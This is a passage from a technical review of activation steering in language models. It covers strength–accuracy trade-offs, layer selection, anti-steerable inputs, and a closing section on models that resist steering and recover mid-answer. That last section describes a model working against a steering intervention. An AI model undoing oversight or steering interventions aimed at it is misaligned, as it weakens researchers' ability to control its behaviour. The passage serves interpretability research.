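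Other evidence is mixed. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared vectors from four steering methods with SAE features for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 in a vector's SAE decomposition at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly more than chance. Resemblance to an SAE feature is therefore a poor test of whether a steering vector is natural. But the neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once, so the directions a model itself writes seem more regular than Hewitt's vector, at least at the strengths that occur without steering.

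A milder form of the effect occurs with ordinary difference-in-means vectors. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered a small Gemma model towards "evil". As they increased the strength, words such as "cold" and "sad" became common before clearly malicious ones did. Hewitt's experiments show that the two assumptions do not always hold, but it is still unknown how often SAE features switch to an unrelated concept. Testing many features over a wide range of strengths would answer this question.

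### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also explain why more steering eventually stops helping. They analyse a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and turns activations into token scores in a single linear step. Let $M(z)$ measure how much more likely token $z$ is in texts with the concept than in texts without it, on a logarithmic scale. Steering at strength $\alpha$ then changes the token's probability from $p_0(z)$ to

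$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{y} p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}}.$$

As steering gets stronger, a token gains probability only while its $M(z)$ exceeds the probability-weighted average over all tokens. This average rises with steering strength, so most tokens that gain probability at first lose it later. At very high strength, nearly all the probability is on the tokens with the highest $M(z)$.

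Suppose a model is about to answer an arithmetic problem, and its answer can start with a number, "Let" or "step". A number has a probability of 80% and an $M$ of 0, and the model gets 25% of problems right when it starts with one. "Let" has a probability of 19.9% and an $M$ of 2, and leads to a right answer 75% of the time. The last option, "step", has a probability of 0.1% and an $M$ of 4, and leads to endless repetition and no right answers.

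| Strength | Number | "Let" | "step" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1 | 34.4% | 63.2% | 2.3% | 56% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 74.2% | 20.4% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 32.9% | 66.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93.7% | 5% |

The vector makes the token "step" more likely even at low strengths, but the token is so rare that this does no harm until the strength passes about 1. A test only at strength 1 would show a gain of 21 points, while a test only at strength 3 would show a loss of 10.

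Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for text in general, the average prediction error grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. Training has already minimised this error, so a small move in either direction can only increase it. They confirmed this U-shaped curve on a million tokens of web text in models from several families. MMLU scores also fell as they steered further towards "evil".

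They conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. Steering can still improve performance on a particular task, because a model trained to predict text well on average can start an arithmetic answer badly. If the gain on the task grows in proportion to strength while the damage grows with its square, weak steering can help even though strong steering hurts. For example, if the gain is 6 points per unit of strength and the loss is 1 point times the strength squared, the net effect is +9 points at a strength of 3, zero at 6 and −16 at 8.

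At very high strengths, the output depends less and less on the prompt as the strength grows, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it. If an activation has a length of 50 and the researcher adds a vector of length 500 at right angles to it, the original activation supplies only about 10% of the length after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the steering vector is added at every position, the token scores approach values set by that vector alone as the strength increases.

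The gap between a useful strength and one that makes the output incoherent can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 (20%) were at 3 and 4 (1%) at 5. The vectors acted on 16 layers at once, which may have made the decline steeper. Incoherent answers also tend to be wrong, as Sprejer and colleagues found with Auto Steer.

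Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separately measured how steering affects a model's preference for a concept and its ability to give a valid answer at all, which they call utility. For each prompt, they took one answer that shows the concept, $A_p$, and one that shows its opposite, $A_n$. They measured preference by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities and utility by their sum. Suppose steering lowers the probability of $A_p$ from 6% to 0.9% and that of $A_n$ from 2% to 0.1%. Preference rises from 3:1 to 9:1, while utility falls from 8% to 1%.

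In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference typically rose in proportion to steering strength at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength. The curves looked much the same when the researchers scaled a LoRA or fine-tuned weights instead of a steering vector, so the trade-off is not specific to steering. A weakness of the utility measure is that it counts a good answer as a failure if it differs from the expected wording.

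Xu and colleagues suggest that normal activations occupy a small region of the possible space. In their account, moderate steering keeps activations close to this region, while strong steering pushes them too far away for later layers to process reliably. Curves based on this idea fit their data closely, but a good fit does not establish the cause, and the probability formula above also predicts a rise and fall without assuming any such region.

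Their explanation suggests limiting how far each activation moves. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares a fixed push with two alternatives in Qwen3.6-27B. With the fixed push, the distance from the target grew steadily to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. With the alternatives, it reached about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion.

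### Predicting which layers will work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes replacing trial and error in choosing a layer with a test that needs no steering. The test applies the logit lens to the activations at each layer and gives the layer a score, called linear accessibility, equal to the fraction of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first. For example, if the correct token ranks first for 28 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of", the layer scores 0.28.

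Billa compared the score with the results of steering for 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, in five models. The rank correlation between a pair's highest score in any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from pairs with scores near zero, which could hardly be steered. Among pairs that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and at least 0.84 in the other three models.

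The test was also useful for choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, the highest-scoring layer was the best or almost the best one to steer for four of five broader task groups. For geography, the last layer scored highest although steering there had practically no effect, and excluding that layer fixed this. Probes were much less useful for choosing a layer. They classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but for sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

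However, steering in these experiments usually counts as successful when it makes the model give a wrong answer. Billa added a vector for one answer to prompts with a different correct answer, and measured how much more likely the vector's answer became. In a demonstration with Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at layer 13 had no effect. Linear accessibility therefore predicts how well steering can control a single token, not whether it will improve performance. It also seems less relevant to changes in how a model works towards an answer. The unknown-entity feature that raised refusals in the same model acted at layer 15, where linear accessibility was zero for all five task groups.

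Billa also measured perturbation sensitivity, which is how much a tiny random nudge to an activation changes the model's output scores. If $h$ is the activation and $f(h)$ the list of scores it leads to, the sensitivity is the average of

$$\frac{\|f(h + \delta\epsilon) - f(h)\|}{\delta}, \qquad \delta = 0.01\,\|h\|,$$

over ten random directions $\epsilon$ of length 1. For an activation of length 100, the nudge has a length of 1. A high value means that later layers greatly amplify small changes, so the result of adding a vector is hard to predict.

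On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then rose to 1,469 at layer 25, the final layer. Across layers, higher sensitivity correlated with weaker steering effects. But sensitivity fell through most of these layers while linear accessibility rose, so the correlation does not show that instability caused the steering failures.

Billa then grouped the failed prompts by their activations and found four types. The ranges cover three of the task groups.

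| Type of failure | Share of failures | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points against the steering direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The activation looks normal, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | High sensitivity, and an activation far from the average |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low sensitivity and little sign of the concept |

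Billa attributes the first type of failure to missing knowledge and recommends trying nearby layers for the third. The first diagnosis is uncertain because the vector is the average activation for prompts with the target answer minus the average for the others. A prompt with a different answer will therefore tend to have a lower projection onto the vector, even if the model knows that answer. The wide ranges show that the mix of failures depends heavily on the task.

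### The same vector can help one input and harm another

Even at a good layer and strength, a vector does not move every input the same way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that in many of the less reliable datasets, almost half the inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning that they moved in the opposite direction. The suspected cause was that vectors encode incidental properties of the questions even when the answer letters are shuffled.

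An average can hide these inputs. Suppose researchers steer a model on 100 two-option questions, and the model picks the option to which it assigns the higher probability.

| Questions | Probability of the correct answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% → 95% | Right → right |
| 15 | 40% → 60% | Wrong → right |
| 30 | 55% → 45% | Right → wrong |
| 15 | 30% → 20% | Wrong → wrong |

Steering raises the average probability of the correct answer from 55% to 63.5%, but accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. The correct answer becomes less likely on 45 of the questions, and most of the average gain comes from questions that the model already answered correctly. If the researchers could steer the model only on the 55 questions that benefit, accuracy would rise to 85%.

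More recent work traces much of the variation to the examples used to build the vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive average effect, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. No type was clearly best. Steering worked better when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated.

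A steering vector describes a behaviour better when the differences it averages agree. Suppose the differences are $(1,\; 0.1)$ and $(1,\; -0.1)$ for one behaviour, and $(1,\; 3)$ and $(1,\; -3)$ for another. Both sets average to $(1,\; 0)$, so they give the same steering vector. Its cosine with each difference is 0.995 for the first behaviour but only 0.32 for the second, whose differences lie mostly along the second axis.

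*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms this on 36 datasets, using 250 pairs of prompts to build each vector and 500 other prompts to test it. Datasets whose differences agreed more had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the six least steerable datasets, some differences were nearly perpendicular to the vector. Researchers can measure this agreement before steering.

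One remedy is to adjust the strength for each input. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit improved the small model's mathematics. Astra had found that the model often got stuck in loops, and built a direction from short texts with and without repetition. The researchers showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along this fixed direction with a strength that depends on the current activation. Training the part that sets the strength improved the results further. This suggests that steering along a feature can raise accuracy by preventing a specific failure, provided that the strength varies with the model's state.

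### Models that recover partway through an answer

The effect of a vector can also change within a single answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them at every token with an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, the researchers amplified a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a better explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, although the steering continued throughout.

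Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The measure counts only recoveries with an explicit restart, so it excludes any answers that returned to the subject without one.

Recovery also depends on steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues found that recovery peaked slightly below the strength at which first attempts scored 30 on average. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

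Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, even without steering. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matching steered runs, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Continued steering therefore makes the correction harder.

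The researchers also tested whether on-topic text alone keeps the model on topic afterwards. Under steering, answers with no prepared opening scored 8.7 for relevance, continuations of an unsteered, on-topic opening scored 30.4, and text that followed the model's own restarts scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues interpret the difference between the last two scores as a sign of resistance that the preceding text does not fully explain. However, they took the restarts from answers that had improved, which would raise the last score even without any special resistance.

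Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce recovery. A prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting had a larger effect, raising recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same mechanism could weaken useful steering, but they did not test this because they amplified only irrelevant features.
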